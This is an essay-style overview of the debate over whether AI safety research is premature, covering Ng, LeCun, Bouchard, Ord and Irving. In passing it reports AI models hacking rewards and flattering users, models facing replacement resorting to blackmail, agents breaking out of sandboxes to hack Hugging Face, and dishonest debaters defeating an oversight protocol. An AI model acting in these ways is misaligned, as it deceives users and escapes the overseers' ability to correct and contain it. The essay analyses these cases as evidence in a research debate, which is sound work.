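# Is AI safety research wasted on systems that do not yet exist, or is it basic science of learning algorithms?

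## What the dispute is about

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most people who do it are thinking about systems more capable than today's. They often discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across the full range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would be far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. Critics have said for more than a decade that such work wastes money and talented people, because nobody can make a machine safe without knowing its design. Some defenders answer that the work takes so long that it has to begin before the machine arrives. Others point to learning algorithms, the procedures that set a system's behaviour from data, where older software followed a programmer's instructions. They say that researchers have to find out how these algorithms work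 to answer safety questions, and that this is worth knowing whatever anybody builds.

### How a neural network gets its behaviour

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A large language model has billions of weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is meaningless.

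Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. To train a speech recogniser, engineers feed in a recording, compare the network's transcript with the correct one and compute the loss. They then use calculus to find the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up a little. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is all the weights, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Repeating this procedure over a huge number of examples is called gradient descent.

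Often there is no correct answer for the model to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, each outcome gets a score (the reward), and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. A program that plays Go is rewarded for winning. For a chatbot, people rate the answers, but having them rate every answer would be too expensive, so engineers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward.

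The makers choose the data, the shape of the network and the score, and the training procedure sets the weights. Nobody writes a rule for what the system should do when a user asks a particular question. The usual methods for making software safe therefore break down, because, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out, they assume that humans explicitly programmed the part that controls behaviour. An engineer can print out every weight in a network and still be unable to predict what it will do with an input unlike those in its training. Researchers call a model's behaviour on such inputs its generalisation, and it can be poor in ways that are easy to miss. In a conversation that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers, which does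 very well on similar recordings and terribly on accented or noisy speech.

### An example of a safety question

Suppose a company rewards an office-cleaning robot for seeing no mess. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) list some things the robot might do: switch off its vision, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from people who would point out new messes. They call this reward hacking. The company wanted a clean office, but the robot's score depends on what its camera detects. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that raises the score, whether that is cleaning or switching off the camera.

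The chatbot version is less cartoonish. As the magazine Asterisk explains, training a chatbot on human ratings may teach it to tell people what they want to hear, which is different from what they would want if they knew everything it was doing.

Researchers can use a small model in a simulated room to study safety questions such as how far a score has to differ from the intended goal before training produces cheating, and how anyone would notice. These questions may matter more as systems improve, since a clumsy robot might never discover how to cheat. Amodei and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way, and that this could be why the problem had received so little study. A critic can take the same observation as a reason to postpone the research.

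### How the quarrel arose

The worry is much older than the research field. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. Asterisk traces much of the work of the 1990s and 2000s to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the non-profits he founded, chiefly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People in that circle expected an abrupt takeoff, and they had inherited a picture of AI as a machine designed by writing code, which is not how deep learning turned out to work. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

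The argument became public after 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how such a system might escape human control. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised an open letter asking for research to make AI "more robust and beneficial", in Galef's words (*January 2015 Newsletter*, 2015). According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the early signatories included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, the president of the main American AI association and all three founders of DeepMind. Days later Elon Musk gave $10 million for a grants programme, and CSER (2015) reported that most of it was for technical research.

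In the backlash that followed, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to the "alarmists" of 2015, including Musk and Stephen Hawking. ITIF (2016) argued that such alarm distracts from the benefits of AI and could discourage investment in it. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, had compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn noticed speaker after speaker at the White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016 insist on discussing only short-term issues, then bring up control and transparency when describing their own research.

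In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the dispute with a survey. He asked 193 fellows of the American AI association when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

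Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the survey was about a date, not a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom's book explicitly did not depend on a breakthrough being near. They were right on this point, though a distant date still affects how urgently anyone should start. Etzioni replied in November, apologizing for having quoted a personal insult to Bostrom but maintaining that claims about the risk should rest on data.

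A separate poll of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, found that nearly half wanted more safety research than there was, while 11% thought the field already gave safety too much priority. So the loudest critics probably did not speak for most of their colleagues. Many researchers seem to have both expected superintelligence to be decades away and wanted more people working on safety.

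### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The paper with the cleaning robot, by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, came out in June 2016. Olah (2016) announced it in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper is about accidents, cases where a designer had one task in mind but the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents into five problems, according to where in the design process things went wrong.

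| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The score leaves out things that matter | Knocks over a vase because that is faster |
| Reward hacking | The score has an easy solution nobody intended | Covers up the mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true goal costs too much to do often | Throws out a phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | Trial and error does damage during learning | Puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
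| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Treats a factory floor like an office |

The problem of side effects is an example of a vague worry that became something researchers could work on. Nobody can list every object a robot should leave alone, so one might penalise change in general by subtracting from the reward a distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀. A robot trained this way would resist all change, including changes made by people in the room. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. But standing still is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box, and a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing depending on how one measures distance. These problems arise without a superintelligence, and Amodei and colleagues argue that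 invoking one tends to make the discussion less precise.

Etzioni liked the paper. He told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions", a remark Amodei repeated with evident pleasure in the conversation Conn published. Amodei said this was because sceptics had mostly objected to vagueness, and this version of the problem was specific enough to write a paper on. He also said that the same five problems, in a system more powerful than humans, were what would lead to Bostrom's scenarios. That claim is much harder to check, and a good deal of the later argument is about whether it is true.

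### The field's standing in 2025 and 2026

After 2016, people came to expect the decisive breakthrough in AI sooner. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, observes that as late as 2021 people tended to put it decades away, but that by 2024 many spoke of it as less than ten years away. AI safety research also grew from almost nothing, but the field was still small in 2023, when Asterisk put the number of people working on the control of extremely powerful systems at more than 100 and fewer than 1,000.

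Students now want to work in AI safety. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard (interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings), compared academics' earlier suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. She told Transformer that safety research is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science. Applications to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, had grown roughly twentyfold in three years. For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Applicants could choose several tracks; 1,683 chose empirical work and 687 chose theory. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists a team at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the British government's AI Security Institute among the partners for that round.

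However, companies and non-profits do more and more of the work, because they have the computers and can publish faster, and universities have not become its centre. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding it. Application figures show that able young people want these jobs, but that would worry anyone who thinks the work wastes talent, so the figures are not evidence against the critics.

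### What "does not exist" means

Critics who say that the field studies systems that do not exist have meant at least three things by it.

Etzioni's survey was about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". No such system exists as of December 2026. Dafoe, Russell and most other defenders never said that one did, so its absence alone does little to settle the dispute.

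Other critics mean AGI, and whether that exists depends on the definition. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which interviewed 17 safety researchers in 2023 and 2024, used a demanding one: a system that does roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Several of the researchers disliked this definition and substituted their own. Today's systems do not meet the paper's definition, though they come far closer than anything did in 2016.

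The most damaging version of the charge is that no system shows the dangerous behaviour, so researchers have nothing to observe. In 2016 this was partly true. The cleaning robot was fictional, although Amodei could already point to Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas after training on too narrow a set of faces. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems to real-world cases. More recently, Anthropic described a project by its own research fellows in which models from several companies, when faced with replacement or a conflict of goals, resorted to harmful acts including blackmail. A critic can fairly object that a model's misbehaviour in an experiment may reveal little about a far stronger model outside one, but a critic who questions the evidence in this way concedes that there is something to study.

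### Three questions in the word "wasteful"

People who call safety research wasteful are usually answering one of three questions, and evidence on one often does nothing for the others.

Whether it is too early for AI safety research depends on when dangerous systems might arrive, how long the research takes, and whether anything learned on present systems will apply to later ones. Etzioni's survey was evidence only about when dangerous systems might arrive.

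A person can think safety research is timely and still think it gets more than its share. Many specialists in AI ethics, who work on present harms such as bias and misinformation, complain that safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", a phrase Häggström quotes. This complaint concerns opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same money or labour. Judging it requires knowing what is spent on safety and what the alternatives would have achieved. Amodei's view in 2016 was modest by comparison. Conn records that he told his interviewer that too few people had been working on safety a year earlier, and that he had no great objection if even a large part of the field ignored the subject.

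One question is whether safety research is worthwhile even if the feared system never comes. That depends on what safety researchers have found out about learning algorithms and whether others would have found it anyway, not on when the system might arrive. Some people in the field had this aim all along. When those interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* were asked how their community might prevent a disaster, their answers included helping to build a fundamental science of AI. If they have succeeded, the objection that the research is too early loses most of its force. Critics could still object that there is too much of it, because real knowledge can be worth less than the resources spent to get it.

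## The case that the work is premature

People who call safety research premature usually have one of four arguments in mind, and many switch between them. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly weakens the argument that powerful systems are far off, but it weakens the others much less, so a critic who comes to expect such systems soon can still think the research is premature.

| Argument | What it assumes | Does it need dangerous AI to be far off? |
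|---|---|---|
| Distance | Dangerous AI is centuries away, and nobody can do useful work on a problem that remote | Yes |
| Missing design | Engineers make a machine safe by working on its actual design, and nobody has a design for superintelligence | No, but it lapses once someone has the design |
| Cheap delay | Knowledge will grow, so a later dollar will buy far more safety | Only far enough off for the later dollar to do its work |
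| Displacement | Attention and money are limited, and hypothetical systems take them from people whom present systems harm | No |

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he moved to Baidu, the Chinese search company. In 2015 he told a reporter for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, people may have colonised Mars and be dying from pollution there, and someone may ask how Ng could fail to care, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might come in hundreds of years, or maybe thousands, and he did not know how to work productively on something so far away.

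Ng also cited machine translation as evidence. Translation programs had by then been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, yet they still translated much worse than people who had read only a small fraction of it. He inferred that humans learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

That inference has held up better than the forecast. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did not appear until 2017, and these models are still trained on vastly more text than any person reads. But they now translate well, and Ng's estimate has changed. In his newsletter, The Batch (2025), he wrote that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can is "still decades away or longer". An AI could match humans without being dangerous, so the two estimates are of different things, and his view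 may have changed less than it seems. Even so, someone who thinks such AI could be decades away can hardly call its dangers as remote as crowding on Mars.

In September 2026 Ng was still calling the extinction warnings science fiction and a publicity wave meant to shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He had told a US Senate forum the same in 2023. Some companies may well have that motive, but it is not evidence about when dangerous systems will arrive.

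The bigger problem is that nobody could be confident that human-level AI was centuries away. In his Quora answer *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng wrote that he and his colleagues all hoped for a technological breakthrough, but that none of them could predict when one would come. If human-level AI depends on such breakthroughs, it might take two hundred years or twenty. Ng could reply that it needs several of them and that they are unlikely to arrive together. That is a decent reason to give an early date a low probability, but not a probability of zero, and people normally do some research on small chances of very large harms.

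### Jets before the turbojet

Yann LeCun argues that engineers don't yet know enough about superintelligent AI to make it safe, an argument that doesn't depend on when such AI might arrive. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, and was later chief AI scientist at Meta. In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote of the need to learn how to control ultra-intelligent AI. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes LeCun's reply that nobody yet had even "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine smarter than a cat. He compared the researcher to someone in 1925 calling for urgent work on controlling aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reprints the post, in which he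 wrote that it would have been difficult to make long-haul jets safe before anyone had invented the turbojet.

He had given a fuller version in an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He argued that anybody can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing one that does not takes thermodynamics, mechanical engineering and decades of fine-tuning, most of it too technical for outsiders to follow. On this view, people who warn about superintelligence are only listing ways it could fail. They also assume engineers would behave absurdly, as if the builders of the first transatlantic jet would put a thousand people on board without testing it and hope for the best.

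If LeCun is right, safety depends on a machine's particular design, and the people who build the machine develop it as they go. He proposes hard-wiring a set of objectives so that the system could not produce an output that broke its guardrails, and he thinks writing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. LeCun has therefore spent years working out how to make a machine safe before anyone has built it, which is much like safety research. He can answer that he does this while designing the machine, and that he objects to people doing it without a design. Both sides therefore accept work on the safety of future systems, but they disagree about who can do it usefully.

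Reward hacking is a partial counterexample to the claim that nothing can be learned before the design is known. Amodei and colleagues described the problem in 2016, a year before the transformer, and chatbots built on transformers later showed a version of it by flattering users. The Batch, in the same issue as Ng's letter, notes that models prone to agreeing with users can encourage dangerous behaviour. Researchers had therefore foreseen a kind of failure without knowing the design. But they had not worked out how to prevent it, and LeCun's argument is mainly about prevention.

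### LeCun's view in 2025 and 2026

LeCun does not think that today's leading systems are early versions of the dangerous ones. In July 2025 he called large language models a "dead end" on the way to human-level AI. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) reports him saying that they lacked four essential abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. In his view, making them bigger would not help. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes his remark that he wanted systems that are safe by design, whereas language models depend on fine-tuning, which is further training to correct a finished model's behaviour. He has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to pursue a different approach.

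In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said there was "no question" in his mind that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He thinks a few conceptual breakthroughs have to come first. This is a much weaker claim than Ng's hundreds or thousands of years, and it gives no reason to expect a long wait.

On 12 October 2026 Yann LeCun told a forum in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. Park (2026), in *Yann LeCun: "AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, a report in Korean, gives two of his reasons. He argued that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, and that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people. He also said that present AI only reproduces what humans already know, except in mathematics and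 software development. That exception is large, because mathematics and programming are among the strictest tests of reasoning. Fifteen months earlier he had listed reasoning among the abilities that language models lack. His list may still be right about the physical world, but it looks out of date, at least about reasoning.

The same month, LeCun dismissed a series of incidents in which AI agents had got out of control, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns". He said the agents were doing what people asked and the sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents totally preventable.

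LeCun could be right about the cause, and the incident would still count against the idea that safety researchers have nothing real to study. If the sandboxes leaked, someone needs to find out how to build sandboxes that hold capable agents. He would probably call this cybersecurity, an old discipline that needs no theory of superintelligence, and much of it is. But the label makes little difference to whether the work is premature, and by his own account many AI companies do not understand cybersecurity.

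LeCun's alternative to language models also has more in common with them than the turbojet comparison suggests. It trains a neural network to form an abstract summary of what it observes, leaving out details that nobody could predict, and trains a second component to make predictions within that summary. Such a machine would still get its behaviour from training. Today's researchers are perhaps in a similar position to an engineer in 1925, who did not know what engine future aircraft would use but could expect them to have wings. How much research on present networks would apply to such a machine is an open question that LeCun's argument does not settle.

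His recollections also suggest that waiting for the design could leave too little time for safety work. He told Manyika that basically every mobile speech recogniser used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition. Image recognition switched within months. If a design for superintelligence spread that fast, safety engineers who started when it was published would have a year or two before it was widely used. LeCun can reply that regulators would never let companies deploy a dangerous machine that quickly, and that early versions would be weak anyway. Both replies depend on his belief that progress will be gradual.

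### Crashes and survivors

TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's account of how airliners became safe, saying that trial and error killed thousands of passengers over the years. LeCun has acknowledged that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but says it will not wipe out humanity. He sees the airliner deaths as a sad part of how engineering works and thinks the comparison with AI still holds.

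The argument from trial and error holds only if the errors stay small enough for people to learn from them. After an air crash, investigators can find the cracked part and change the design, because the crash destroyed only one aircraft. Defenders of early safety research think that a failure of superintelligence might leave nobody able to run the next trial. LeCun's best answer is again that progress will be gradual, so weak systems will fail in instructive ways before strong ones exist. The agent incidents of 2026 fit that picture quite well, since they caused limited damage and people could study them afterwards. But they are evidence only about systems at the level of 2026, and defenders of early research also expect the early failures to be mild.

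The turbojet argument often comes with a broader one, to which a different objection applies. LeCun and others argue that people once feared writing, the printing press, trains and computers, and that since most of these fears look silly now, the fear of AI will probably look silly too. But every technology on that list turned out to be acceptably safe. The list leaves out warnings that were correct, such as those about passenger airships and certain pesticides and food additives. Survivorship bias makes the list poor evidence, because a sample made up only of things that passed a test cannot show how often things pass it. To learn how often alarms about new technology are false, someone would have to collect the correct alarms as well.

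Critics have a good defense of the turbojet example. LeCun's main claim is about when safety engineering becomes possible, which does not depend on whether the technology eventually became safe. Engineers could not have made airships safe before anyone had built one, either. Survivorship bias therefore undercuts the inference that AI will become safe because jets did, but not the claim that nobody could have done much for jet passengers in 1925.

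### Bombs in the 1890s

Yarrow Bouchard became interested in effective altruism before it had that name. The movement tries to find out how to do the most good, and AI safety is a leading cause within it. In a 2026 essay on the blog Strange Cosmos, *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, she argues that we should, but much less than safety advocates want and on different projects.

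Bouchard's central example is about nuclear weapons. Suppose that people in the 1890s had somehow come to fear, correctly, that someone would invent bombs able to destroy cities, and that a country might set one off by accident and kill millions of its own citizens. They would not have known whether the bombs used gravity, ice or energy from other dimensions, so they could not have pictured how an accident might happen. By the late 1930s and 1940s physicists understood much more, and she suggests that people's ability to prevent accidental detonations had by then grown by a factor of millions.

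She concludes that delay is rational when people don't yet know how to reduce a risk but expect to learn. She thinks funders should start with no more than a few million dollars and raise the sum if evidence of danger accumulates or someone finds a promising way to reduce it. The initial money should pay credentialed researchers to study basic questions to academic standards: which technologies might lead to AGI, whether anyone can predict its arrival, and whether it would be dangerous at all. She compares this with NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for threatening asteroids, and with the satellite volcanologists want for detecting eruptions, both of which would gather information before anyone pays for a large defence.

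A little arithmetic shows what the argument needs. Let k be the number of times more safety that a dollar will buy later than it buys today, and let q be the chance that someone spends the later dollar in time for it to work. Waiting is better when

q × k > 1.

If k is a million, waiting is better even if q, the chance of acting in time, is only one in a thousand. If k is 3 and q is one in four, their product is 0.75, so the dollar does more good today. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on k, and Bouchard bases her very large value of k on the bomb.

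The 1890s are convenient for Bouchard's argument because nobody yet knew that atoms have nuclei, and there was nothing resembling a bomb to experiment on. An AI researcher in 2026 has systems that learn, pursue goals over long tasks and sometimes misbehave. Anyone who thinks AGI will grow out of such systems will place the present much nearer to 1940, where k is modest. Bouchard denies that anybody knows how AGI will work, even in the most general terms. If she is right, the 1890s are the better comparison, but her example cannot show that she is right.

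The source of k also matters. Knowledge of the nucleus grew because physicists did experiments during those decades. If everyone who might study AI safety waits for knowledge to improve, some of that knowledge will not be produced. Bouchard can reply that the physicists were doing physics and that none of them worked on bomb safety in 1900. Ordinary AI research might likewise supply most of what safety researchers will eventually need. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the history of particular discoveries, and the bomb example does not establish it.

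Her plan also depends on people recognising the evidence when it comes, but she names no threshold. She lists the evidence for danger that she considers important, including philosophical arguments, surveys, forecasts, investment and benchmark scores, and finds it very thin. She leaves out the experiments in which models facing replacement resorted to blackmail. She might reasonably consider them weak evidence about AGI, but they are just the sort of information-gathering she asks for. LeCun's response to the Hugging Face hack suggests how hard it could be to agree on a trigger, because people can disagree about whether an incident is a warning sign or the result of a badly built sandbox.

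Bouchard is more persuasive when she criticizes appeals to precaution. Safety advocates often say that even a small chance of extinction justifies their projects. She imagines asking for $100,000 to study how the *Tao Te Ching*, the ancient Chinese classic, could reduce the risk from AGI, just in case it saves the world. A donor could accept the need for precaution and still turn her down, because a large danger does not make every response to it useful. Advocates need a separate argument that each project would help.

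### People whom present systems harm

The argument from displacement is that research on superintelligence draws attention and resources away from more immediate problems. This objection can be made even if superintelligence is coming soon and early research on it would be useful. Ng wrote in his Quora answer that fears of killer AI were already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom" while AI was about to put people out of work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, made a similar complaint in September 2026, after a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic said on television that humanity might be gone in five years. Marcus (2026) writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI already causes harm, that many of its risks are real, and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies"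 has made things worse.

Specialists in AI ethics have made this case most forcefully. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, partly for fear of losing control of them. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender, with their colleagues Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. These harms have identifiable victims and culprits, and the four critics argued that debating the goals of future machines lets the companies avoid responsibility.

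The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had described the pattern in general terms in 2007, in *If and Then*, a paper about the ethics of nanotechnology. He noticed that speculative ethics tends to begin with an "if" and end with an urgent "then". For example, if engineers ever manage to enhance human bodies in some astonishing way, society will face a grave moral problem, so ethicists had better start on it now. This reasoning drops the "if" and treats a merely possible future as a reason to act in the present. Nordmann blamed enthusiasts and opponents equally. He argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on incredible futures when credible ones need attention.

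Safety arguments that fit this description are easy to find. They move within a page from "a superintelligence might seize power" to "how shall we stop it from seizing power?" A careful defender can keep the "if" by giving it a probability and weighing the harm accordingly, as an insurer does. Nordmann's supporters can reply that insurers have records of past fires, whereas a probability for an unprecedented event is a guess, however precisely it is stated. That is a fair criticism of precise numbers, but it does less to show that the future in question is not credible, especially now that LeCun, the most prominent sceptic, has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain.

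Displacement also requires that safety and ethics compete for the same resources. They quite likely compete for public attention. A television interview about extinction takes time that a producer could have given to job losses, and a legislature can pass only so many bills. It is less clear that they compete for research money and staff. A donor who came to AI because of extinction might otherwise have paid for work on pandemics, and an engineer who studies reward hacking might otherwise have built products. None of these critics traces money or staff from one field to the other, so the charge against technical research is reasonable but unproven.

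The two kinds of harm can also share a cause. The Batch reported in November 2025 that OpenAI, facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, had changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In a test of 1,000 conversations about mental health, the share of desired responses rose from 27% to 92%. Finding out why a model gives troubled people the answers they want to hear, and training it to stop, helps people now and is a small case of the control problem that worries safety researchers. A critic can point out that pressure from regulators, parents and courts was enough to make OpenAI do this, and that it needed no theory of superintelligence.

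## The case for starting before the systems exist

Many defenders of AI safety research accept that nobody has built a superintelligence or knows how one would work. They want to start anyway because some of the research may take years and a mistake at the end may be impossible to correct. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work against threats to humanity's survival does the most good. He answered that it depends on the kind of work, and he conceded a good deal to the critics.

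### When an hour of work is worth most

Ord begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help against it. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different part of AI mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Something like this happened to the early theorists who pictured AI as a machine that people would design by writing code. Bouchard similarly argues that delay does little harm. Ord roughly estimated that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

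He then gives four reasons to do some work early. The first is course setting. If a movement is training specialists to fight one risk when it should be training generalists, the waste grows every year until somebody notices. The second is self-improvement. Someone who plans to take a degree should take it early in her career, when she has more years left to use it. The third is growth, which works like compound interest. Money that earns 3% a year above inflation doubles in about 23 years and then buys twice as much labour. Ord thinks that an hour spent recruiting people early on could yield a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that recruits too fast may lose its values or collapse. The last is serial depth. Some tasks have stages that people must finish in order, just as builders must put up the ninth storey of a skyscraper before the tenth.

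Only serial depth is a direct reason to do technical research early. The other reasons favour planning, training and recruiting, as Ord himself concluded. He wanted people to concentrate on these for the next decade and leave most research on specific risks until after that. He allowed some exceptions, such as research that shows whether a risk is credible or that makes the subject respectable enough for other academics to join. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was probably useful in this way, since even Etzioni praised it.

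Ord's advice also depended on how far away human-level AI seemed. In the survey he used, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. People who now expect such systems within a few years can see the threat more clearly and have little time left for growth, so by Ord's reasoning they should mostly do technical research. Those who still expect the systems to take decades, as Ng does, have more reason to follow Ord's 2014 advice.

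### Six steps in a row

Suppose that making a system safe takes six discoveries, each of which builds on the one before and takes two years. The whole job takes twelve years. If the dangerous system is five years away, researchers who start today will have made two discoveries and be halfway to the third when it arrives. Hiring ten times as many people would not let them finish in time, because nobody can begin work on the fourth discovery without the third. To finish in time, they would have to cut the work on each discovery from 24 months to 10.

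More generally, if S is the number of years of work that people must do in order, and P is the number of person-years that they can share out, then n researchers need at least

S + P/n years.

As n grows, P/n shrinks towards zero, but S stays the same. This is a serious problem for the cheap-delay argument. A dollar spent later may buy a million times more safety than a dollar spent today, but it has no chance of working in time if fewer than S years remain.

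The example does not justify a large budget, however. A small group may be able to do the first step as fast as a big one, so serial depth is a stronger reason to start early than to spend heavily early. Bouchard's few million dollars might be enough for an early start.

Nobody knows how large S is for AI safety. Ord was less certain about serial depth than about anything else on his list, and the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the outlook is very rough if the problem needs deep theory that takes decades to build, but that researchers might make progress in six months or a year if they merely lack the right definitions.

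Irving has since co-founded Resolution, an organisation that studies how to keep a superintelligence under control. He plans to have AI do much of its theoretical work, since computers can check proofs. A critic can argue that this plan is a reason to wait, because if AI could soon do a two-year step in two months, all six steps would take one year. Irving answers that much of the evidence in this field is harder to score than a proof, so automation may be least useful for the work where researchers most need it.

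He also described some research that did go in sequence. One hope for supervising very capable AI is to have two systems argue in front of a human judge, so that the judge can spot the truth without being able to work it out alone. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested this with people, who debated the answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She found ways for the dishonest side to win, changed the rules to block them, and found more. Eventually she found one she couldn't block, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so long and complicated that neither side can locate the error, then challenges the opponent to point to it. She might not have met this problem at the start, when debaters had easier ways to cheat. But her rounds took far less than two years each, and a single hard problem, still unsolved, has held researchers up since.

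### Failures that allow no second try

Irving thinks engineers can learn from failure when making AI more capable, but perhaps not when aligning it, which means getting it to pursue what its developers or users intend. When DeepMind trained AlphaGo, its Go program, by having it play against itself, it sometimes looked superhuman against its earlier versions but then lost badly to a person. The engineers noticed, changed something and tried again. When an attempt to make a model more capable fails, the model is weak, and people notice because it isn't useful. But a failed attempt to align a superintelligence could produce a model that takes control, leaving no chance to try again.

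Irving's illustration supposes that, with superintelligent models, each kind of failure happens 20% of the time. Consider five deployments in a row and treat the chances as independent. The company should expect about one disappointing model, which costs it some time. The chance of getting through all five without a takeover is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

so disaster happens about two times in three. To keep the total risk below 1%, the company would need to bring the risk of each deployment down to about 0.2%, a hundred times lower. A failure rate that a business could live with in its products would be hopeless here.

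Irving chose the 20% as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. He also doesn't believe that people get exactly one try. Companies have released models that lied or cheated more than the previous ones, and then changed the training. The argument therefore applies only to systems strong enough to prevent people from correcting them. It also assumes that weaker systems will give too little warning. Irving thinks this is likely because he expects models to behave differently once they pass human ability. LeCun, who expects gradual progress, would reject that assumption.

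Another objection is that if people can't judge a superhuman model's work, perhaps they can't train one either, and capability will stall before it becomes dangerous. Irving acknowledges this possibility, but he expects that models able to do a month of difficult software work will already be strong enough for progress to continue past the human level.

If Irving is right about all this, the knowledge has to exist before the first dangerous system does. That justifies starting years early only if the research takes years. If it takes six months, people can start six months ahead. Slowing down the construction of the system would also provide time. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years and wants the slowdown to happen now.

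### Time to find the mistakes

Finished research may still be wrong, and other people need time to find the errors. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argues that expert review is not enough and that solutions "must also be age tested". It gives the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, in which another mathematician found a flaw eleven years later. A company that adopts a safety method in the year it is published is relying on work that others have had little time to check.

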